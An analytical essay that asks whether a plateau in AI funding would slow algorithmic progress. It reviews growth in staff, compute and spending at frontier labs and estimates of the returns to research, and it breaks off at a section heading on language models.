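# AI Research Staff and Spending After a Funding Plateau

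## What is the argument, and what does it take for granted?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves mainly because companies train models with more computing power each year and researchers find methods that use it more efficiently. One argument about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, is that both kinds of progress depend on the same budgets, which pay for chips, research staff and their experiments. Those budgets have grown very fast. If companies and their investors stop raising them, growth in computing power will slow, and on this argument progress in methods will slow too.

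*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. Suppose a lab needed 900 units of training compute last year to build a model of a certain skill, and a better method cuts this to 300 this year. Its *algorithmic efficiency* (A), the inverse of the training compute that the capability requires, has tripled. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually define it this way, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. If the lab also has four times as much training compute as last year, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

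Those multiples are close to the real ones. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, estimates that training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on language models, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, ranging from just under three to about four times a year. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their continuous growth rates (g) add up. On Todd's figures, g is ln 4, or about 1.39, for training compute and ln 3, or about 1.10, for algorithmic efficiency, so better methods supply a little under half of the total. If training compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress kept its old pace, effective compute would still triple every year, so it matters a great deal whether algorithmic progress would keep that pace.

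*Research effort* (R) is the combined input to the search for better methods: human researchers (L), experiment compute (E) and AI systems that do research work (K). Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses to try out ideas, as opposed to training the released model or serving users. A lab that goes from 1,000 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments to 2,000 researchers and 20,000 chips has doubled its research effort, leaving AI systems aside. If it hires the people but adds no chips, research effort less than doubles, because twice as many people share the same machines.

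A *funding plateau* is a period in which yearly spending on AI stays high but stops growing, or grows far more slowly than before. For example, a lab reaches a plateau if its yearly spending doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, doubles again to $40 billion, and then stays at $40 billion.

### The four steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Algorithmic progress has needed research effort that keeps growing.
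2. Rising investment in AI paid for that growth.
3. Investment will at some point stop growing at anything like its recent pace.
4. Algorithmic progress will therefore slow together with the growth in chips.

When funding plateaus, the lab's research team stops growing, and the argument depends on the claim that this growth was what kept progress steady. The argument doesn't require layoffs. At $40 billion a year, the lab can keep all its researchers and run as many experiments as before, and probably more, since chips improve and the same money buys more computing power each year.

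An example with invented figures shows how progress could slow when a lab stops adding staff. Suppose the first tripling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1,000 researcher-years, the next takes 2,000 and the next 4,000, because researchers find the easy ideas first. A lab that doubles its staff every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, triples its efficiency every year. If it then stays at 4,000, the next tripling needs 8,000 researcher-years and takes two years, and the one after that takes four. Progress continues but keeps slowing, even though the team is four times its original size. If every tripling took only 1,000 researcher-years, the same team would triple efficiency four times a year, and the argument would fail. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort produces, and on whether people or computing power limit the research.

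Another reading of the record supports much the same conclusion for a different reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gain between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data. The benefit of both depends on how much compute a lab uses. If that is right, part of what looks like the result of research is a by-product of larger training runs, and it would dwindle once training compute stopped growing, however many researchers stayed on. However, the estimate relies on extrapolation and ends before 2024, when labs began to get large gains from training models to reason.

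The claim that investment paid for the growth in research effort looks like the safest of the four, since salaries and chips both cost money. In an appendix of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) remark that a slowdown in computing power would plausibly come with a slowdown in hiring, because the same investment process drives both, but they do not test this. The claim about investment can be checked against records of how fast staff and budgets have grown, and it holds only if the two have risen together.

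The levelling-off of investment is a forecast, and it had not happened by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at four times a year for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI. Both are frontier labs, the companies that train models near the highest current capability. The argument also implicitly assumes that research budgets would stop growing when AI funding did. But much of the money now goes into capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres. A company with a flat total budget could therefore build fewer data centres and hire more researchers.

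The conclusion also assumes that nothing else, most obviously AI systems, will replace the growth that new hires used to supply. It implies that the slowdown would appear fairly soon, since one that took twenty years to show would be little help in forecasting the 2030s. Funding booms have ended in other research fields, and what happened to output there is relevant to both points.

### Who has made it

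Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, gave an early version of the argument in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He described a scenario in which AI progress might stall. Training runs grow to about $100 billion, and software progress then falters because AI already makes up a large share of all research, leaving few physicists and computer scientists to move over from other areas. After that, resources for AI grow only as fast as the economy and the population. Shulman called the rapid shift of resources into AI "a one-time thing", and for that reason thought advanced AI much likelier in the following ten years than in any later decade of the century. Measured in factors of ten, a little more than half of the growth in computing power for AI since 1952 took until 2010, and the rest came after. While inputs grow as fast as they have since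 2010, each year carries an unusually high chance of reaching whatever level advanced AI requires.

Shulman added that some of what people count as software progress depends on having more hardware, because more computing power allows more experiments and because some efficiencies appear only in very large training runs. This qualification anticipates the 2025 work on transformers and scale.

A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same point in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means roughly a system that can do almost any cognitive job. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s, followed by a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. Computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion would be near the limit of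 what companies or whole economies can afford, and beyond that spending could rise only with economic growth, about 2% a year. Algorithmic progress would also slow, because spending would grow more slowly and so would the number of researchers, since most of the best scientists and engineers would already work on AI. Aschenbrenner called the forecast about algorithms the most uncertain part.

Todd's article for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, is the fullest current statement of the argument. It was published in March 2025 and revised in October 2026. It gives brief evidence on workforce growth: OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled over the same period, and the number of machine-learning papers has doubled roughly every two years. The employee counts include salespeople, many of the papers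 do nothing for frontier models, and Todd grants that the workforce that advances capabilities is hard to define. But if that workforce has to double every one to three years to keep progress steady, the supply of talent must run out at some point. Todd expects growth to last until the end of the decade and slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can substitute for researchers by then.

In this account, computing power also faces limits. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might be able to support growth of only 20% a year in world chip production from 2029. With better chips as well, computing power for AI would grow by about 50% a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. If growth in the research workforce slowed dramatically too, it would take five to seven.

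The longer estimate implies that algorithmic progress slows severely but is far from stopping. At the old rates, effective compute grows by a factor of 144 in two years. Spreading that growth over five to seven years means a factor of 2 to 2.7 a year. If computing power accounts for a factor of 1.5, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.8 a year, down from 3.

Todd draws a conclusion from this about the odds of AGI: if AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived before 2028–2032, the chance of its arriving in any given year falls substantially. He gives about 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, but warns that his estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

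Money plays a smaller part in all three versions than the four steps suggest. Todd expects hiring to slow because talent runs out, and chip growth to slow mainly because factories cannot keep up even when there is enough money. In Shulman's version, the stall begins when there are no more researchers to recruit from other fields. Only Aschenbrenner says that growth in both money and people must end. A shortage of either talent or funds would stop research teams from growing. But under a talent shortage, a rich lab can still raise salaries, buy more chips for its experiments and pay for AI systems to do the work, whereas a funding plateau limits all three.

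Todd describes one way funding could level off, as part of the case against fast progress. In this scenario, AI masters tasks with clear, checkable answers but stays poor at long, messy ones. Once it has taken over the work it can do, revenue stops growing, free models catch up with paid ones, and companies can no longer justify increasing research spending each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar scenario, in which huge investments fail to earn revenue and companies sharply cut back on scaling. Capability gains then depend more heavily on algorithmic progress, which the report seems to assume would continue despite the cuts. The four-step argument implies that the cuts would slow algorithmic progress too.

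### The case that software can carry on alone

The opposing view starts from the fact that making more chips requires factories, which take years to build, while a better training method requires none. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put the main delay in software improvement at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Shulman said in the 2023 interview that a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while better software can be used immediately on every chip a company already owns. At the end of an investment boom, that would be an enormous number of chips. Davidson and colleagues also estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 factors of ten before it met physical limits, equal to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

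None of this yet contradicts the argument, because a frozen team on a fixed stock of chips can keep finding improvements for decades while finding them ever more slowly. The view does conflict with the argument once AI systems join the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a modelling study from Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, holds experiment compute constant and has AI do all the research. The amount of research labour is then proportional to software quality, so each improvement in A increases K. If this loop is strong enough, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up by itself while human staff and computing power are held constant. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop on its own about a 50% chance of being that strong, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation.

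Defenders of the argument can answer that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) starts from this premise and concludes that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted known improvements by whether they depend on large amounts of compute. The improvements that don't depend on it gave gains equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute, but the most valuable improvements did depend on it. The study covered only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, so it left out the reasoning methods behind much of the progress since 2024.

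Both sides accept that software can still improve after the amount of hardware stops growing. They disagree about what would make research effort grow once budgets stop growing, and the answer depends heavily on what AI systems can do when the plateau comes. If they are still assistants to human researchers, a research team of fixed size is a fair model of what follows. If they can already do most of the research themselves, the end of hiring may hardly matter, and progress is limited by the number of experiments that the existing chips can run.

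## How fast have AI research staff and budgets grown?

The number of AI researchers, their computing power and the funding for both rose over the same years, as we would expect if investment paid for the growth in research effort, but they rose at different speeds. The data are patchy because frontier labs rarely publish how many researchers they employ or what they spend on research. Outsiders estimate these figures from total employee numbers, job advertisements and counts of papers. Since October 2026, they have also had the prospectus that Anthropic filed before offering its shares to the public.

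### Employees at three frontier labs

Anthropic has the best-documented numbers. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from the technology news site The Information, that it had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 towards the end of that year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company said in its filing that it had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Its staff grew 62-fold in three and three-quarter years, tripling every year on average.

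OpenAI had not published a prospectus when Anthropic did, so OpenAI's numbers come from press reports and the company's remarks. Pasricha gives two counts that fall between Todd's figures for 2021 and March 2025.

| Company | Date of count | Employees | Growth factor per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2023 | 85 | |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | 3.5 to 4 |
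| Anthropic | End of 2024 | 940 | About 3 |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 5,300 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2021 | 300 | |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | About 2.5 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 3,000 | 2.8 to 3 |

Anthropic's growth factor has gradually fallen, although the number of people it adds each year has kept rising, from about 200 in 2023 to about 2,500 a year since the end of 2024. Some changes of pace have causes other than money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a November 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that the company had grown from about 300 to 800 people in seven or eight months and then deliberately slowed its hiring.

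Google DeepMind has grown more slowly. Todd reports that its staff at least tripled, which works out to a factor of at least 1.3 or 1.4 a year. Some of that growth may come from a merger rather than hiring. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, whose staff were already doing AI research for the same parent company. A count that starts with the old DeepMind and ends with the merged one will include their transfer as growth in research staff.

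### Why the published figures differ

Published estimates of annual growth in OpenAI's staff range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of two to three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether AI research could come to accelerate itself, cites two of the higher estimates. Epoch AI estimated that total staff at frontier labs grew by a factor of around two to three a year over 2023–2025, and Whitfill and Wu (2025) found the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI over 2022–2024.

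Much of the spread comes from the choice of period. OpenAI hired slowly until early 2023, a few months after it released ChatGPT, and very fast afterwards. Its staff grew from 300 in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, a factor of between 1.7 and 2.1 a year, depending on when in 2021 it had 300 employees. Measured from February 2023 to March 2025, the factor is 2.7 a year.

Staff growth rates depend heavily on the company chosen, because a small firm can multiply its staff with relatively few hires. In 2023 Anthropic more than tripled its staff by adding 215 people, while OpenAI added 395 and only doubled. The average of the two growth factors is about 2.8, but the companies' combined staff grew 2.3-fold. The combined figure is more useful for the argument about a plateau because it reflects the total labour that went into the work.

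Sources also count differently. Epoch AI collects company statements and reports in established media, looks for full-time permanent staff rather than part-time data contractors, and warns that the counts are not fully consistent. Market-research firms such as RocketReach and PitchBook sell their own estimates, which tend to be higher. These can draw on LinkedIn profiles and surveys, and the firms rarely explain their methods in full. In autumn 2025 they estimated that OpenAI had about 7,400 people, roughly six months after the count of 3,000. For both figures to be right, OpenAI would have had to more than double in half a year, so much of the gap probably comes from different counting methods.

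Using Epoch AI's counts instead of the market-research numbers lowers the growth estimate for OpenAI but raises it for Anthropic. A trend fitted to the market-research numbers up to autumn 2025 gives growth by a factor of 2.0 a year for OpenAI and 2.4 for Anthropic, while one fitted to Epoch AI's counts gives 1.7 and 3. The estimate of 1.6 for OpenAI is therefore not an outlier, but it understates how fast the company grew after ChatGPT, when most of the spending happened.

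### How many of these people do research?

All of these counts include lawyers, recruiters, accountants and a growing sales force. Sales staff may help pay for research, but the argument is about the people who find better training methods.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the jobs that leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, becoming the largest category at both. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Much of the increase in sales and related roles came from technical staff who help customers use AI in their businesses. These roles rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Many of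 those hires can presumably program, and a count of "technical staff" would include them, though their work has little to do with algorithmic progress.

Growth in total staff could greatly overstate growth in research staff. Suppose that 40% of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, an invented figure, and that 12% of everyone it has added since is a researcher too. The company would have had about 380 researchers at the end of 2024 and about 900 in September 2026. Its research staff would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, while its total staff grew by a factor of 2.7 a year.

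The real difference is probably smaller. The 12% describes a single month in 2026, and research may well have had a larger share of hiring in 2025, before the sales effort expanded. Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, because one listing for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none, and a team with twenty openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. A lab that recruits its best researchers by approaching them directly would advertise few research jobs, however many it filled. Even so, the share of openings in sales rose by at least ten percentage points at both companies within a year, and the make-up of their staff very likely shifted in the same direction.

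It is also unclear which jobs count as research. Anthropic was hiring for teams that build simulated environments where models learn new skills by trial and error, which could count as engineering or research. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips, 15 for a consumer device and seven for robotics. Many of these hires will do research in the ordinary sense without making language models cheaper to train. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority and with researchers and engineers counted separately, so that economists can treat each group as a separate input.

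These problems also affect comparisons between companies. Google's sales organisation sells Google DeepMind's models, so DeepMind has little need to hire salespeople. Epoch AI similarly cautions that its staff counts for DeepMind and OpenAI aren't directly comparable, because many OpenAI employees do support jobs that at Google are done outside DeepMind. DeepMind's staff probably includes a larger proportion of researchers, so its slower growth may be a better measure of growth in research labour than Anthropic's 2.7-fold increase. xAI, by contrast, was advertising 27 jobs for people who prepare and label training data. Other labs mostly buy that work from contractors, whom their staff counts leave out.

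### Papers, authors and conference submissions

Measures of the whole field don't count salespeople, but they have other problems. The number of machine-learning papers used to double about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, received about 9,500 submissions in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025 by its organisers' count, a factor of 1.2 a year. Submission counts include some work more than once, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another conference. A count of distinct authors would be closer to a count of people, but it would give a student with a single paper the same weight as a full-time researcher and miss researchers at frontier labs who have stopped publishing.

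By any of these measures, the field has grown far more slowly than the leading labs, which have expanded partly by recruiting from universities and other companies. If a group of labs grows by a factor of 2.7 a year while the field grows by a factor of 1.4, the group's share of the field nearly doubles each year. A share that started at 1% would reach 100% in about seven years, so the labs' pace depends on a supply of trained people that must eventually run short.

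Paper counts were a reasonable guide to the number of researchers when each paper took a person weeks or months to produce, but AI has weakened that connection. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers on arXiv, usually before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

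Machine-learning papers had doubled at the same speed for years, but arXiv's total covers many fields whose workforce grows slowly. The number of physicists and mathematicians did not double between 2024 and 2026, so most of the increase must come from more papers per person, and some of those papers contain less work than a paper used to. Nobody can say how much of the growth in machine-learning papers since 2024 has the same cause.

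The cap also makes the series harder to keep using, because a team with six papers to post in a month can spread them over three co-authors' accounts. That would raise the number of submitters without adding any researchers. Paper counts up to about 2023 are still a usable rough record of the field's growth, but later counts are better evidence of how much easier papers have become to write.

### What labs spend on computing power

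Most frontier labs rent their chips from cloud companies, so the cost appears almost entirely as a running expense rather than as capital expenditure. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense over the same six months was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), 3.8 times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier.

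The longer record shows a similar pace. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and $7.33 billion in 2025, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). That implies average growth of 4.1 times a year. OpenAI's spending started from a higher base. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* cited reports that OpenAI's cloud bill for that year would exceed $15 billion, around three times the 2024 figure.

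These sums cover much more than research, because the same expense line includes the chips used to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its compute bill rose less than fourfold. The company may have served customers far more efficiently, but serving them probably also took up a larger share of its chips. If so, its computing power for research grew more slowly than its total computing power.

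A rise in spending can also reflect higher prices. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company told investors part of its capacity came from short-term deals that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Anthropic bought more computing power that quarter, but the increase was smaller than the roughly 75% rise in its bill. Over several years, spending usually understates growth in the number of operations a lab can run, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

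### What labs spend on people

Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, 5.9 times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. If headcount grew 2.7-fold over those twelve months, its average pace, the cost per employee more than doubled.

The main reason is that Anthropic pays its staff largely in shares, whose value has soared. Of the $2.6 billion increase in personnel expenses, $1.9 billion was stock-based pay and about $0.5 billion was cash. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average cost per employee at $106,920 a month in the third quarter, based on the amended filing. Stock accounted for $1.1 billion of that quarter's $1.7 billion in personnel expenses. Spending on staff is therefore a very poor measure of research labour in a boom, because much of its growth reflects what investors think the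 company is worth.

The filing also shows that Anthropic's sources of funding have changed. In 2023, its personnel costs were more than twice its revenue, so investors were paying for its staff. In the first nine months of 2026, those costs were $4.8 billion, or 15% of revenue, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. The claim that investment paid for the growth in research staff fits the early years well, but for 2026 it is more accurate to say that customers pay the salaries, and investors and customers together pay for chips.

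Staff now account for a small part of Anthropic's costs. The company's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, which left it with an operating loss. Well over half of that spending went to compute and about a tenth to personnel.

### How the research budget divides

Anthropic has two main expense lines, one for personnel and one for compute and infrastructure, and neither separates research from other spending. The best evidence on how research computing is divided concerns OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You, published by Epoch AI in October 2025, that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development (R&D) went into final training runs and the other 90% went into experiments. The paper defines experiment compute as training that did not directly affect the weights (learned numbers) of a public product. This definition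 includes large models that OpenAI trained but never released, as well as small trials.

OpenAI does not seem unusual. Denain and Wu (March 2026) estimated similar proportions for Chinese companies, as did Morrison and colleagues (2026) for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

This split limits what a lab could do by moving computing power around in a funding plateau. If a lab has 100 units for R&D and uses 90 for experiments and 10 for final training runs, cancelling every final run would give it only 11% more for experiments and leave it with no new model to sell. By contrast, doubling the final runs to 20 units would cut experiments by only 11%. A lab with a frozen budget could therefore keep making its training runs larger for a few years by cutting experiments, but to expand experiments by more than a small amount, it would have to use chips that now serve customers.

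The growth rate of experiment compute is uncertain because OpenAI's compute split is known for only one year. If the split has stayed about the same, experiment compute has grown at about the same rate as total R&D compute. As a rough guide to that rate, the total computing power of the world's AI chips is growing by about 3.3 times a year (You et al., 2026).

Research effort combines people, experiment compute and AI systems, and Cunningham and colleagues show how to put their growth together. On their assumptions, the growth rate of research effort is the average of the growth rates of its inputs, with each input weighted by its share (S) of R&D spending:

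g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If we leave out AI systems and assume that people account for a third of R&D spending and experiment compute for the rest, research effort grows at a rate of 1.10, so it triples every year. This assumes that staff grows by a factor of 2.5 a year (g = 0.92) and experiment compute by 3.3 (g = 1.19). Giving people two-thirds of the weight lowers the factor only to 2.7, because both inputs have grown at similar speeds. If people keep a weight of one-third but research staff grows by a factor of only 1.6 a year, as in the invented example about Anthropic, research effort grows by a factor of 2.6.

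As long as experiment compute makes up most of the research budget, its growth matters more than staff growth, so the doubtful quality of the staff data is less of a problem. However, no series directly measures the growth of experiment compute. Research effort could also be estimated by adjusting total R&D spending for price changes. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index fits AI research, since the price of computing power falls quickly and wages do not fall. Anthropic's share-based pay would make such an index even harder to construct.

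Leaving AI systems out was reasonable for 2023 but is hard to defend for late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of their R&D budgets labs spend on running AI for research, but Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A factor of 2.6 to 3 a year is therefore a fair estimate of the combined growth in human researchers and their experiments, but is probably too low for total research effort in 2026.

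### The measures side by side

| Measure | Growth factor per year | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff, Anthropic | 3.0 from January 2023 to September 2026; 2.7 since the end of 2024 | How fast the company expanded, from its own filing for recent years | How many employees do research |
| Total staff, OpenAI | 2.7 from February 2023 to March 2025; 1.7 to 2.1 if the count starts in 2021 | How sharply hiring sped up after ChatGPT | Growth in 2026, or growth in researchers |
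| Total staff, Google DeepMind | At least 1.3 to 1.4 from 2021 to March 2025 | Growth at an older lab with few salespeople | How much came from the merger with Google Brain |
| Sales share of job openings | Up from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI in one year | The direction in which staff are shifting | The number of people hired, or the make-up of existing staff |
| Machine-learning papers | 1.4 before AI helped to write them | Long-run growth of the wider field | Work that labs keep private; growth in people since about 2024 |
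| NeurIPS submissions | 1.2 from 2020 to 2025 | Demand for places at one large conference | Separate pieces of work, since authors resubmit rejected papers |
| arXiv submissions, all fields | 1.4 from September 2024 to September 2026 | How much faster researchers now produce papers | Growth in the number of researchers |
| Personnel spending, Anthropic | 5.9 from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 | What the company pays for labour | Growth in labour, because share prices inflate the cost |
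| Compute spending | About 4 at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI | How fast the largest part of the budget has grown | The portion that goes to research; changes in price |
| Experiment share of R&D compute | About 90% at OpenAI in 2024; no series over time | How little a lab could add to experiments by cutting training runs | Growth in experiment compute |
| Researchers and experiment compute combined | 2.6 to 3.0, by a rough calculation | The approximate pace that a funding plateau would interrupt | The contribution of AI systems |

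## How much algorithmic progress does more research effort buy?

Frontier labs have roughly tripled their research effort each year, counting people and experiments but not AI systems. By the most widely used estimate, algorithmic efficiency has also tripled each year, so each 1% increase in effort has come with an increase of about 1% in efficiency. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is called the *returns to research* (r). It links growth in research budgets to the rate of progress they can sustain. Researchers have estimated r for chips, chess programs, image recognition and language models. Plausible values for AI range from below 1 to well above 2.

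### The research equation

Most estimates of r rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it relates the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) to current research effort (R) and to the efficiency that researchers have already reached:

yearly gain in A = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much more researchers find when more of them work at the same time. Doubling research effort doubles the yearly gain if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

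The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the yearly gain into a growth rate:

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a research team of fixed size can keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the team's growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. The invented lab needed twice as many researcher-years for each new tripling of efficiency, so with λ equal to 1, its β is about 0.63, because 3^0.63 is about 2.

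The condition for steady progress follows in four steps:

1. Take logarithms of both sides: ln g_A = ln θ + λ × ln R − β × ln A.
2. Work out how fast each term changes. The constant doesn't change, ln R rises at the rate g_R, and ln A rises at the rate g_A. So ln g_A changes at the rate λ × g_R − β × g_A.
3. Progress is steady when g_A stays the same, which requires λ × g_R = β × g_A.
4. Divide by β: g_A = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R.

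Growth in research effort speeds up algorithmic progress, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it. If effort starts to grow faster, progress speeds up until these two effects balance again. If effort grows by 20% a year, efficiency can grow in the long run by 20% a year when r is 1 and by 44% when r is 2. If effort stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls towards zero for any r, as long as β is positive.

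### Chips and the whole economy

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across various industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising while research productivity (progress per researcher) was falling sharply. In their best-known example, doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in productivity at about 6.8% a year.

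The 18-fold rise is compatible with a very high r, although people often cite it as evidence that research yields less and less. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, a growth rate of 0.35 per year. Since the pace held steady while productivity fell by 6.8% a year, effort must have grown by about 6.8% a year. Dividing 0.35 by 0.068 gives an r of about 5. Over four decades, chip companies doubled their research effort roughly four times and doubled density about 21 times. Ideas became harder to find (β was above zero), but increases in effort still produced large gains in density.

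The estimate for the American economy as a whole is much lower. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues used. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32, and a fuller statistical model gives about 0.25.

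The value for chips is therefore about twenty times the value for the economy. Because the values vary so widely, a figure from another industry is of little use for AI, and the estimate has to come from AI itself or something close to it.

### Chess and other software

The best-measured software case is Stockfish, a frequently updated open-source chess program. Each better version needs less computing power to match the strength of an older one. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's published ratings into a measure of efficiency, with 255 data points between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers completed each day on the program's main testing platform, which is closer to experiment compute than to a count of people.

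The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. Doubling the number of tests raised the pace of improvement by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency lowered the pace by about 28% for the same number of tests. These exponents give an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1.

Simply dividing efficiency growth (55% a year) by growth in tests (23% a year) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This method works well if effort and efficiency both grow steadily, or if effort keeps rising and λ is large. Stockfish meets neither condition, and its efficiency also jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best-known estimates for language models use the same simple division, so they may also be unreliable.

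For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured effort by counting how many different people had written papers on each subject. They started with a range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
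|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition and other computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of experience needed to learn a task) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimization | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

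SAT solvers improved far more slowly than computer vision but have a much higher r, because the number of authors grew by only about 8% a year, while in computer vision it nearly doubled every year. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a paper's conclusion that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

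Other researchers have relied on these figures because they had nothing better. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites them for its default software r of 1.25. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the work behind the figures the most detailed study of returns to software research to date, but describes the evidence that r exceeds 1 as inconclusive. Much of the interest in that threshold comes from the debate over self-sustaining acceleration.

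### Estimates for language models

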